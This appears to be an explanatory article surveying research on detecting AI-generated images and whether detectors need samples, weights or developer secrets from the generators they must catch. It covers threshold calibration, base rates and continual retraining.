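# Do synthetic media detectors need access to the generators they must catch?

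## Detectors, generators and the levels of access between them

A synthetic media detector is a program that scores how likely it is that an AI model, called a generator, made a given image, recording, video or text. Detection is possible because generators tend to leave statistical traces, called artifacts, in their output. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), early image detectors relied on traces of upsampling (the step in which an image model enlarges a small internal picture to full size) and on the frequency patterns that go with it. Those traces often reflected one way of building a generator, so a detector could recognise images from one type of model far more reliably than synthetic images in general.

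This matters more because the people who build detectors can't examine every generator. New generators appear every month, and many of the most used are closed. The company keeps the weights (the model's numerical parameters) to itself, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). A detector may therefore have to judge the output of a model whose weights its builders have never had and that they may never have sampled.

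Human judgement is a poor alternative to detectors. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is about 54%, close to chance. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54% accuracy, with 165 users and a set of 120 deliberately difficult images, and saw little improvement when people tried again. In a larger experiment at Microsoft, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found that 62% of about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz were correct. The three studies used different images, so the differences between their results mean little, but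 in none of them were people accurate enough for a newsroom or a platform to rely on.

### From examples to a verdict

The usual way to build a detector is to train a neural network to classify images labelled as authentic or synthetic. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty that grows with its confidence in wrong answers. Given a new image x, the network outputs a single number, the logit f(x), which can be negative or positive and arbitrarily large. The standard function 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. The detector classifies the image as synthetic if this score is above a threshold. Most detectors set the threshold to 0.5 by default, which corresponds to a logit of zero.

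A classifier works almost perfectly on the generators that supplied its training examples but poorly on others, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*. A classifier trained on images from generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators, often misses images from diffusion models, a newer family that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. Retraining on diffusion images does not restore performance across the older family, or even across other diffusion models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the network memorising the fingerprints of the generators in its training set and learning little else.

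A generator is unseen by a detector if none of its output was in the detector's training data. Even a generator with public weights can be unseen, as a newly released one is by every existing detector. A closed generator stops being unseen once a detector's builders buy some of its output and train on it.

### Good ranking, bad verdicts

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The catch rate is the share of synthetic items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of authentic items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the catch rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random synthetic item scores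 above a random authentic one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless. Suppose it scores every authentic photograph between 0.01 and 0.05, and every image from some new generator between 0.10 and 0.40. Its AUROC is 1 because every generated image scores higher than every authentic one, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it flags none of the generated images.

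In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) tested nine published detectors on images from generators absent from the detectors' training. Most of the detectors erred mostly by labeling fakes as real. They hypothesize that a detector learns to respond to particular artifacts in the fakes it trained on, and labels an image authentic when those artifacts are missing.

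The reasoning behind their remedy is short. After training, the logit approximates the log-odds that an image is synthetic, given the mix of images in the training set:

f(x) = log [P(synthetic | x) / P(authentic | x)]

When a new generator changes how synthetic images look but photographs stay the same, the correct dividing line between them moves from f(x) = 0 to f(x) + Δ(x) = 0. Δ(x) depends on how much more or less common an image like x is among the new fakes than among the old ones, and on any change in the overall share of fakes. If Δ(x) is roughly the same for all the new generator's images, their scores have all shifted by about the same amount, so their ranking is preserved and moving the threshold by one constant corrects the classifications. Whether Δ(x) is roughly constant has to be tested on data.

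On one standard benchmark, a detector's errors on unfamiliar generators seem to come largely from a badly placed decision threshold. RINE, a detector trained on fakes from a single version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, classified 53% of images correctly when tested on GLIDE, a text-to-image model from 2022. Half of the test images were authentic, so if nearly all the errors were missed fakes, RINE caught about one fake in fifteen. Yang and colleagues changed only the threshold, using 100 images drawn from the test data, and accuracy on GLIDE rose to 97%. Average accuracy across eight generators rose from 82% to 98%.

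Those 100 images were labelled and included output from the generator that the detector was failing on. The repair therefore requires some access to that generator's output, though as few as ten images gave good results. Yang and colleagues also offer a version that needs no labels. It uses the average logit of a batch as the new threshold and does nearly as well, but their batches were half synthetic. In a stream where one image in a hundred is synthetic, the average would fall in the middle of the logits for authentic photographs, and the detector would flag a large share of those photographs.

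Detectors can also fail in ways that adjusting the threshold cannot fix. Yang and colleagues tested the same nine detectors on Chameleon, a set of about 11,000 synthetic images that had fooled human annotators, mixed with nearly 15,000 photographs. Before any adjustment, the detectors were 57% to 63% accurate. Labeling every image authentic would have scored about 58%. With adjusted thresholds, none exceeded 68%, and RINE improved by less than half a percentage point. The scores of fakes and photographs overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them well.

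An accuracy figure alone cannot separate the two failures, and it can also overstate how well a detector would perform in use. The accuracy figures in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), for instance, use whichever threshold best separates authentic from synthetic images in the test set itself. Someone facing a new generator has no labelled test set for choosing that threshold unless they can get samples. The gap between ranking and verdicts also appears in products that people can buy or download. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) found it in some of the 36 systems they compared on only 100 images.

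### How many flags are right

Even with a sensible threshold, the share of flags that are correct depends on how rare synthetic items are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic images, has a 5% false positive rate, and checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are synthetic. It flags 90 of the synthetic images and 495 of the 9,900 authentic ones, so about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

In general, if π is the share of synthetic items in the stream,

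share of flags that are right = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

AUROC does not show this, because it is the same whether fakes make up half of the stream or a thousandth of it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the interruptions are justified, but that share falls to 8.3% if only one in a thousand is.

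*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) treats 1% as a plausible share of synthetic images in a general content stream. At that share, about 13% of the alerts from the ensemble of detectors under test would be correct, against 57% for a single detector whose false positive rate was roughly nine times lower. Measured shares can be far smaller. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and classed 0.052% of them as AI-generated. At that share, fewer than one in a hundred flags from the detector in the worked example would be correct. The measurement is now old and covers only profile pictures, so it is a poor guide to what circulates in 2026, but it gives an idea of how low a false positive rate may have to be.

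For this reason some researchers first fix the false positive rate, at 1% for example, and then report how many fakes the detector still catches. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues for this on practical grounds. False alarms on authentic media burden a moderation team, and a detector with a strong AUROC can be unusable if its catch rate drops sharply at a strict threshold.

Anyone with a good collection of authentic images can estimate a detector's false positive rate without using a generator, but estimating its catch rate for a particular generator requires output from that generator.

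### Levels of access

What a defender can get from a generator ranges from nothing at all to secrets that only its developer holds.

| Level of access | What the defender has | What it lets the defender do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing from this generator | Train on other generators, or on authentic material alone, and hope that the result carries over |
| Outputs found online | Items that other people made and posted | Add examples to the training set, with uncertain labels and an unknown history |
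| Query access | The ability to send prompts and keep the outputs | Make labelled examples to order, on chosen subjects |
| Query access with token probabilities | The same, plus the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word | Measure how predictable a text was to the model suspected of writing it |
| Weight access | The model's parameters | Run the model freely, reconstruct a suspect item with it, or modify it |
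| Developer-held secrets | A watermark key or a log of outputs | Check an item for a hidden mark, or look it up among past outputs |

Query access gives a defender much more information than found outputs do. An image picked up from social media has usually gone through post-processing (changes made after generation, such as compression, resizing or a screenshot), and nobody can be sure which model made it. With query access, the defender knows the source, chooses the subject and receives the file as it left the service. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) used 2,700 images from OpenAI's closed GPT Image API, nine for each of 300 descriptions, without any knowledge of the model's internals. Querying at this scale is now routine. Xu and colleagues are more concerned about the practical difficulties. They point to the huge number of customised and fine-tuned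 models in circulation, the restrictions on commercial APIs, and the delay between a generator's release and the day a retrained detector is ready.

Token probabilities matter mostly for text. A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and assigns every candidate a probability before one is selected. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) lists methods that use these probabilities as one branch of statistical text detection, separate from classifiers that learn from labelled examples. With an image model's weights, a defender can run a comparable check by passing a suspect image through the model and measuring how closely the output matches the original. As Jia and colleagues describe, an image close to what the model has learned may reconstruct differently from a camera image. The main secret held by developers is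 the private key they use to write and read a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the output.

The levels are not strictly cumulative. A developer can use its own key to run a public checking service without releasing the model's weights, and someone who downloads an open model gets no log of what other people have made with it. The levels are also needed at different times. A detector's builders need samples only while building or adjusting it, but a method that relies on token probabilities or reconstruction needs a model each time it checks an item. If the generator is closed, an open model has to stand in for it.

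Researchers disagree about how much of this access detection requires. One view is that a detector needs none, because generators share enough artifacts that a detector built without access to a given model can still catch its output. Another is that artifacts differ too much between models, so a detector needs fresh samples from each new generator. The most demanding view is that reliable detection requires the generator's weights or the help of the company that made it.

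## The view that detectors can work without the generator

Artifacts shared across generators are one reason to think a detector can catch a generator its builders have never sampled. Another is that synthetic images may lack something photographs have, in which case the builders don't need any synthetic images to make the detector.

### One GAN catches other GANs

The first strong evidence came in 2020 from CNNSpot, a detector trained on images from a single generator. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) describes how it was trained. CNNSpot's developers used ProGAN, an early generative adversarial network, to make 360,000 images covering 20 kinds of subject. They added 360,000 photographs and trained an ordinary image classifier to separate the two sets. During training they blurred some images and recompressed others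 as JPEG files, which proved critical for detecting images from other generators.

The classifier generalized, at least to other GANs. It was about 80% accurate on CycleGAN and GauGAN, neither of which was used in its training. It was better at ranking images by how likely they were to be synthetic, and its best version reached a mean average precision of 94% across the GAN family. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are synthetic, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Like AUROC, it measures ranking, and chance gives about 50% when half of the test images are synthetic.

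Ojha and colleagues looked for the reason in the images' frequency spectra, which show how much fine, repeating detail a picture contains. They kept only the fine detail of 2,000 images from each generator, averaged it and computed the spectrum. StarGAN and CycleGAN left a distinct repeating pattern. Images from two diffusion models had no such pattern, and their spectra looked much like those of photographs.

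The classifier failed on diffusion images. It caught 3% of the fakes from one latent diffusion model (a type that works on a compressed version of the picture), 5% from a second diffusion model, and 5% from an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E. It still classified more than 99% of the photographs correctly. Ojha and colleagues call such a detector's "real" class a "sink class" because the detector assigns it every image without GAN patterns, including new kinds of fakes.

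A badly placed threshold explains only part of this. Ojha and colleagues gave the classifier the best possible threshold for each test set, an advantage it would not have in practice. Average accuracy over all the test sets rose from 65% to 76%, but on the diffusion models and the DALL-E imitation it stayed between 60% and 70%, because the classifier's scores did little to separate those images from real ones.

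### Features that nobody trained for detection

If training on fakes teaches a network to look for one easy pattern and ignore the rest, one remedy is to use a network that was never trained to detect them. Ojha and colleagues took CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and left its parameters unchanged. CLIP turns each image into 768 numbers, called features. Because CLIP hadn't been trained to separate fakes from photographs, its features still described many properties of an image that a purpose-built detector might have discarded.

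Their simplest detector has no training step. It stores the features of ProGAN images and of photographs in two banks, then gives a new image the label of the bank with the closest match, measured by the angle between feature vectors. A variant fits a single linear layer on top of the frozen features. With ProGAN as the only source of fakes, both versions reached 82% to 84% accuracy on the unseen diffusion models and the DALL-E imitation, compared with 53% to 58% for versions of CNNSpot.

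Two further experiments support their explanation. When Ojha and colleagues trained the whole CLIP network on the ProGAN task, average accuracy fell to 61%, slightly below CNNSpot's. The benefit therefore came from freezing the features, not from the larger network alone. They also trained detectors on fakes from a latent diffusion model and tested them on GANs. The linear detector reached 97% mean average precision, while a conventionally trained network reached only 60%. Images from these two quite different families of generators seem to share something that CLIP's features capture.

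The released version of this detector does poorly on newer generators. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, tested it on 21 of them and measured 54% accuracy. The design does much better when retrained. Mu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, retrained it on GenImage, a collection from eight generators of about 2022 and earlier, most of them diffusion models. On QwenImageBench, a 2026 collection, its AUROC was 90%, higher than that of several more elaborate detectors trained on the same fakes. This may be the best evidence for shared artifacts, since fakes from old generators were enough to train a detector that ranks images from much newer ones fairly well.

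Researchers still commonly test new methods by training on one generator, and scores on this test keep rising. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports 97.3% average accuracy for a detector trained on ProGAN alone. However, its test set grew out of Ojha and colleagues' work, and the generators in it are now several years old. A detector can score well on old benchmarks and still fail on newer ones. In *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran SAFE, another detector trained on ProGAN alone, on six benchmarks. It was about 96% accurate on the three that contain mostly older generators and 45% to 59% accurate on the other three.

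### Thousands of generators

Park and Owens suspected that detectors failed on new generators because they had been trained on images from too few generators. No earlier collection they knew of covered as many as 20. They wrote a program that downloaded text-to-image models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, starting with the most popular. It produced about 400 images from each of 4,763 models, all of them latent diffusion models and many of them modified copies of Stable Diffusion. Park and Owens hand-picked 19 more models for variety, including GANs and diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and added about 41,000 images from each. They kept another 21 models for testing only, for a total of 4,803.

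Eleven of the 21 test generators were commercial, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Google's Imagen 3. The detector was a standard vision network, not specially designed for forensics, trained on 2.7 million synthetic images and as many authentic ones. On the 21 unseen generators, it reached a mean average precision of 0.991 and an accuracy of 92.5%. A detector trained on GenImage's eight generators scored 0.938 and 85.7% on the same images.

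Here too, the ranking was better than the classifications. With one threshold for all 21 generators, the larger detector misclassified about one item in thirteen.

To test whether variety was responsible, Park and Owens kept the number of training fakes at 100,000 and varied the number of generators they came from between 3 and 3,333. Performance rose with the number of generators and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. It rose even on GANs and pixel-based diffusion models, although every training image in this experiment came from latent diffusion. In a related comparison, a thousand randomly chosen models made better training data than the ten most popular ones at every training set size. The difference was larger for accuracy than for average precision, so variety may also help set the right threshold.

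The number of generators matters less than how much they differ. When detectors were tested on commercial generators, training on images from the 19 hand-picked models worked better than training on images from the 4,763 downloaded ones, even though the downloaded set had more than twice as many images. Training on both sets worked better still. Thousands of variations on Stable Diffusion show a detector many ways that people resize, compress and fine-tune, but few different ways to build a generator.

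This is good evidence that a detector can catch closed generators it has never sampled, but weaker evidence about future generators. The test generators date from roughly the same years as the training generators, and a few of the non-commercial ones are faster versions of Stable Diffusion, which has many relatives in the training set. Park and Owens say they do not intend people to use detectors trained on their data directly in the wild. They cite the risk of falsely accusing an artist of faking a picture, and describe error rates as "still too high to be used in many important applications".

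### When adding generators makes a detector worse

Qin and colleagues argue that variety has a cost. They call the pattern "benefit then conflict": the first few additional generators help a detector, and later ones confuse it. Their explanation starts from a standard identity in statistics. If X is an image's features and G is the generator that made it, the total variance of the fakes is

Var(X) = E[Var(X | G)] + Var(E[X | G])

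The first term is the average spread within each generator's output. The second is the spread between the generators' averages, which grows as the generators become more different. Photographs have no second term. As the fakes spread out, they start to overlap with the photographs, and a simple boundary can no longer separate the two.

Qin and colleagues compared photographs with fakes from one, two, four and eight generators, and then from thousands. As they added generators, the spread of the fakes grew while that of the photographs stayed about the same. The Fisher ratio, which is the distance between the two classes divided by the spread within them, fell, and so did accuracy. The fall was worse for a frozen CLIP network than for a network whose parameters could all change during training.

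This experiment supports only limited conclusions because the total number of fakes stayed between 8,000 and about 9,000 throughout, according to the supplement to *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*. The detector saw 8,000 images from the single generator, 1,000 from each of the eight, and two from each of the thousands. Adding generators therefore left it with far fewer examples of each and a harder task. Park and Owens also fixed their total, but at 100,000, and they tested every version on the same generators from outside the training set. In their experiment, more generators helped or made no difference.

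A second experiment, in which Qin and colleagues retrained several published detectors on 550,000 images from about 4,700 generators, shows more clearly where the harm arises. The frozen CLIP design from Ojha and colleagues averaged 60% on four benchmarks, compared with 77% for its ProGAN-only version. Yet Swin-T, a general-purpose vision network with no forensic design, reached 90% with the same training data. More generators hurt detectors that could not adapt their features or that looked for one particular artifact. This also reconciles Ojha and colleagues' results with those of Park and Owens, who found that freezing the network made detection worse. Freezing protects a detector from overfitting to one generator, but limits what it can learn from thousands.

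Qin and colleagues propose a remedy called GAPL, which describes every image in terms of a few typical patterns, or prototypes. They take 2,000 fakes each from ProGAN, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney, along with an equal number of photographs, and train a small network on top of frozen CLIP features. They then extract 64 main directions of variation from that network's internal features, half from the fakes and half from the photographs, to serve as the prototypes. Finally, they train the detector on images from the 4,700 generators, making small adjustments to CLIP and forcing the detector to represent each image as a weighted mixture of the prototypes. This prevents the features from spreading out further than the prototypes do, however many generators they add.

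The table gives accuracy in percent from their comparison. The last column is the average over six benchmarks, of which the table shows four.

| Detector | Generators in training | GenImage | Synthbuster | Chameleon | Community Forensics test set | Average of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 1 (ProGAN) | 95.5 | 44.7 | 59.2 | 50.0 | 73.6 |
| B-Free | 1 (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 87.3 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
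| D3 | 9 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 61.0 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| Park and Owens | about 4,700 | 84.0 | 87.0 | 77.5 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| GAPL, by Qin and colleagues | about 4,700 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 71.0 | 89.4 | 90.4 |

GAPL has the best average, but it does worse than Park and Owens' detector on Chameleon, the collection of fakes that had fooled human annotators. Most of its improvement seems to come from adjusting CLIP. Accuracy on four benchmarks was 72% without that adjustment, 89% with the adjustment but no prototypes, and 96% with both. GAPL also depends partly on a closed generator, since Midjourney produced a third of the fakes used to build its prototypes. Qin and colleagues count 29 of the 55 test subsets as coming from generators absent from the training data. They call it an open problem whether generators built on fundamentally new techniques will leave detectable artifacts.

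More surprisingly, B-Free was trained on images from one generator and came within two points of a detector trained on images from thousands. Its builders made their fakes with a model that redraws parts of existing images, so that the fakes and the photographs would have the same subject matter. Carefully chosen training images can apparently replace much of the variety that comes from using many generators.

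B-Free also raised far fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the 1,000 real photographs in the Synthbuster test, compared with 10% for GAPL and 15% for Park and Owens' detector. This matters most where synthetic images are rare. B-Free caught at least 88% of the fakes from eight of the nine generators, but only 43% of those from GLIDE.

### Learning from photographs alone

Every detector so far has learned from fakes. If the problem is that detectors memorise particular fakes, builders could train them only on real photographs. A detector would then label any image that differs enough from photographs as synthetic, whatever made it. The sink class, which is the default label for unfamiliar images, would change from real to synthetic.

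*Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs both authentic and synthetic images for only one of its two training steps. The first step trains a network to compress and rebuild CLIP features using images of one class, either all authentic or all synthetic. The network rebuilds features of the other class less accurately. The second step trains a small classifier on the pattern of errors, using labelled examples of both classes. When trained on GAN fakes, the method averaged 94% average precision over 15 generators, but only 73% on Midjourney.

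ConV, the detector introduced in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), uses no fakes. It starts from DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions or labels, partly by learning to give similar features to an image and slightly altered copies of it. ConV is based on the idea that these features should stay more similar for the kind of image DINOv2 was trained on than for other images. The detector makes 20 altered copies of a suspect image, with small changes in geometry, colour or sharpness, and compares their features with those of the original. If they differ by more than a threshold, it flags the image.

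Zhang and colleagues report that ConV has an average AUROC of 87% on nine generators. They also measured 88% on 1,000 frames they collected from videos made by Sora, OpenAI's closed video generator. Both results are good for a method that needs no training, but its design did depend partly on fakes. Zhang and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv2 on the nine generators, got AUROCs between 63% and 87%, and kept the size that scored best. They also found that images from newer generators lie closer to photographs in DINOv2's features, so the signal is getting weaker. They therefore built a second version, F-ConV, which learns to push the two groups apart. It scores 94% on the nine generators, but it trains on generated images and so gives up ConV's main advantage.

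Mu and colleagues later ran ConV on six benchmarks and found an average AUROC of 72%. RealStats, another method calibrated only on photographs, averaged 56%. It combines several existing statistics, measuring how unusual each one would be for a photograph. On three of the six benchmarks its AUROC was below 50%, so it tended to rate photographs as more suspicious than fakes. Calibrating a detector on photographs is not sufficient unless it measures the right properties of them.

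### How RACE works

Mu and colleagues' detector, RACE (Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence), is the strongest case so far for learning from photographs alone. It takes three measurements of an image and compares each with what is normal for photographs. Mu and colleagues use 5,000 authentic images to train it, 1,000 to establish the normal ranges, and another 5,000 to set the detection threshold.

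RACE first measures how close the image is to known photographs. It describes the image with features from DINOv2 and with a code that a small network, trained only on photographs, computes from CLIP's features. It then finds the 16 most similar images in a bank of 5,000 photographs. The score is the average distance to those 16, and a larger distance makes the image more suspicious.

Next comes a test of how the image responds to noise. RACE adds three kinds of very faint noise, one at a time, with a strength of about one brightness level out of 255. For each kind it computes

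r(x) = 1 − cosine similarity between the features before and after

An image whose features move more than those of a typical photograph gets a higher score. This resembles ConV, but with much smaller disturbances.

The third measurement concerns fine local traces. RACE cuts three small patches from the image and passes them through Noiseprint++, an existing network that brings out the marks left by cameras and image processing. It summarises each patch in 1,968 numbers. A second network, trained on photographs, reconstructs these numbers and should do so less accurately for fakes. The score counts only the errors on 24 of the numbers, which describe the faint residue that Noiseprint++ leaves after removing the picture's content. The other numbers provide context for the reconstruction. Counting errors on all 1,968 lowered the average precision from 95% to 87%.

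RACE puts every score on a common scale by subtracting the median score for photographs and dividing by a measure of the spread in photographs' scores. It averages the first two scores into a global score, then gives the global and local scores equal weight in the final score.

The threshold also comes from photographs. Mu and colleagues score 5,000 photographs set aside for this, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position ⌈5,001 × 0.95⌉ = 4,751 as the threshold. RACE flags any image that scores higher, and the threshold stays the same for every generator. If a new photograph is statistically interchangeable with those 5,000, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs, so the chance that RACE wrongly flags it is at most 5%.

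RACE had an average AUROC of 96.59% across the six benchmarks, which include images from recent closed generators such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. This was the highest of the 14 detectors compared, but only one point above the next best, a supervised detector called DDA. On GenImage, which supplied DDA's training fakes, DDA did much better than RACE. On QwenImageBench, RACE scored 95.34% and DDA 81.32%. Veritas, which Mu and colleagues ran with its published weights, did slightly better than RACE on QwenImageBench, at 95.94%, but much worse on GenImage.

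Using local traces alone, RACE had an average precision of 89.3%. Adding closeness to known photographs raised that only to 89.8%, and then adding the noise test raised it to 95.4%. Most of the last gain came from QwenImageBench and a second benchmark, EvalGEN. Directly comparing an image with the authentic reference images that RACE is named for therefore does little without the noise test.

### Whether RACE detects fakes or collections

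The guaranteed 5% false positive rate depends on new photographs resembling the calibration photographs. Mu and colleagues tested this by keeping the GenImage fakes fixed and changing the source of the photographs. The calibration images came from the first three collections in the table, and RACE had never used the fourth.

| Source of photographs | AUROC | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
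| LSUN | 97.75% | 2.15% |
| MS COCO | 97.10% | 3.96% |
| ImageNet | 93.59% | 7.90% |
| Open Images | 90.64% | 9.05% |

The average of the first three false positive rates is 4.7%, close to the target. The promise therefore seems to hold for the mixture but not for one of its parts. An ImageNet photograph is more than three times as likely as an LSUN photograph to trigger a false alarm. On Open Images the rate is nearly double the target. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, a rise from 5% to 9.05% would cut the share of flags that are correct from about 15% to 9%. RACE's own share is unknown because Mu and colleagues do not report how many fakes it catches at its fixed threshold.

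The table also leaves it unclear what RACE has learned. Its training, reference and calibration photographs all come from LSUN, MS COCO and ImageNet, collections released between 2009 and 2015. Images in such collections have been resized and compressed in their own ways, and RACE's most useful measurement is sensitive to that processing. A program that only recognised pictures from these collections, and flagged everything else, would score very well on these benchmarks. Differences between real and synthetic images in file format and subject matter are a known problem for detectors in general.

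RACE does more than recognize which collection a photograph comes from. A detector that did only that would have flagged nearly all of Open Images, and RACE flagged 9%. Heavy JPEG compression, which overwrites much of an image's earlier processing history, lowered RACE's average precision on one benchmark only from 93% to about 90%. IAPL, a supervised detector, fell from nearly 100% to about 67% under the same compression. But the fakes were identical in all four rows of the table, and RACE's AUROC varied by seven points, so part of the score depends on where a photograph comes from.

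Open Images is also a mild test, because it is another older collection of web photographs. Recent phones merge several exposures and smooth away noise before saving a picture, which could alter the traces RACE measures. None of the four collections is recent enough to show how RACE would treat such pictures. If it flagged too many of them, its builders could raise the threshold by recalibrating on a few thousand new photographs, without access to a generator, but RACE would then miss more fakes.

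## The view that detectors need fresh samples from each generator

Some researchers think detectors need regular updates, as antivirus software does, because the only way to measure how many of a new generator's fakes a detector misses is to test it on that generator's output. When a generator comes out, someone collects images from it, adds them to the training set and updates the detector. This doesn't require the generator's weights, because the detector learns from images alone.

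### Adding generators in order of release

Epstein, Jain and colleagues ran the founding experiment for this view in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023). They collected 570,221 images from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023, along with about 225,000 ordinary images from the web. They trained a standard image classifier on images from the oldest generator and tested it on all 14. They then added the other generators to the training set one at a time, in order of release, and retested after each addition. Each round of training started from the previous round's parameters and used all the images added so far.

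Six of the 14 generators were closed, and Epstein and colleagues scraped most of the images for those six. They took DALL-E 2 images that people had posted on Reddit and cropped off the bottom 16 pixels, where OpenAI's web interface put a visible watermark. They scraped Midjourney images from Discord, the chat service where people used the generator, and dated each batch by the day they scraped it because nobody outside the company knew exactly which version was running. They queried Firefly, made by their employer Adobe, and got images without the watermark that its web interface added, an option other researchers might not have had.

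Once a generator was in the training set, the detector separated its images from real ones almost perfectly and caught at least 96% of them. It kept catching them as later generators were added. For most of the later generators, the AUROC was already 0.98 or more just before they were added, including all four versions of Midjourney and both versions of Stable Diffusion.

The catch rates varied much more. The detector had a perfect AUROC on GLIDE but caught only 15% of its images, again because the threshold was misplaced. Its catch rate on Firefly was still fairly low after training on all 13 other generators, and Epstein and colleagues conclude that Firefly differs significantly from the earlier models.

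Similarity between generators explains much of the pattern. Adding images from the original latent diffusion model to the training data improved detection of its direct descendants, including Stable Diffusion, and of Midjourney, whose design was secret. Epstein and colleagues conclude that a regularly retrained detector can catch unreleased generators "as long as they are architecturally similar". Performance drops substantially after a major change in architecture.

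### Seven years of generators

*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) turned this procedure into a standard test covering a longer period. It uses 36 generators dating from March 2017 to August 2024, divided into nine periods of four. Each generator supplies 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. After each period, the detector trains on images from every generator so far and is tested on the next four. The test images are first compressed, resized and cropped to imitate what happens to pictures on social media.

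Pellegrini and colleagues argue that regular retraining helps a detector catch current generators and also prepares it for models that nobody can sample yet, because traces from known generators will probably resemble those of their successors. They prefer retraining to methods that adapt to a new generator from a handful of its images, because in the hardest cases there may be no images to adapt to.

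A follow-up, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues, 2025), ran four pretrained networks through the test. With standard settings, the average AUROC on the next four generators was between 85% and 95%, depending on the network. The best combination of settings raised the strongest network, DINOv2, to 97.4%. Two of the most useful changes were unrelated to generator access. Compressing training images up to three times, as repeated sharing does, added 3.2 points on average, and making four passes through the data instead of the standard one added 3.6.

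These are good results for generators the detector had never seen, but they don't show how many fakes it would catch at its existing threshold.

### Why updating makes detectors forget

Retraining on every image collected takes more computation with each new generator. Training only on images from the new generators takes less, but it makes the detector worse at recognising images from the old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

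Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, give an approximate formula for it. Let θ_old be the network's parameters before an update and θ_new its parameters afterwards. The loss is the penalty that training reduces, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives for the old generators, taken at θ_old. The increase in that loss is then about

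½ (θ_new − θ_old)ᵀ H (θ_new − θ_old)

The earlier training ended close to a minimum, where the slope is zero, so there is no first-order term. Forgetting therefore grows with the square of the distance the parameters move, and it is worst in directions where the old loss curves steeply.

One remedy, called replay, is to keep some of the old images and mix them into each update. Pellegrini and colleagues compared it with full retraining, which gave an average AUROC of 96% on past generators, and with training on new images alone, which gave 91%. Training on new images alone also scored three points lower than full retraining when tested on the next generators, so old fakes help a detector recognise future ones. Their best replay method shrinks each generator's share of the stored images to a half, then a third, and so on. It came within a point of full retraining on the next generators, using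 43% of the computation. They project that that figure would fall to about 12% after 20 years of updates.

Wang and colleagues tested a detector on 27 generators from 2017 to 2024, updating it only when its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%. The detector was CLIP-based and had initially trained only on ProGAN. It needed 13 updates, each using between 100 and 1,000 new training samples. Training on just those samples brought accuracy on the new generator close to 100%, but by the end the detector averaged only 74% over all the generators it had learned. Retraining from scratch on all the data gave 96%.

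Their own method reached 92%, with a store of only 500 old images. It penalises parameter changes that would raise the old loss, and trains on distorted copies of the new images to get more out of a small sample. After update number T it also takes a weighted average of the old and new parameters:

θ = ((T − 1)/T) θ_old + (1/T) θ_new

Most of the gain came from the averaging, which raised the final accuracy from 81% to 91% without replay. The 500 stored images then added about one point.

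Some of the detector's apparent adaptation to new generators during these updates may have been adaptation to a new file format. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 87% when Stable Diffusion 2.1 joined the sequence, and its images were the first in JPEG format after a series of PNGs. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of several other detectors on the same images to JPEG compression.

### Forgotten features and displaced boundaries

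A detector can forget an old generator in two ways. Its features may stop registering the generator's artifacts, or the features may survive while the boundary between authentic and synthetic shifts, so that it no longer separates that generator's output well from authentic media. In *DECODE*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found clear evidence of the second problem. As their detector learned new generators, its accuracy on Google's Imagen 3 fell while its AUROC stayed high, and realigning the boundary recovered most of the loss.

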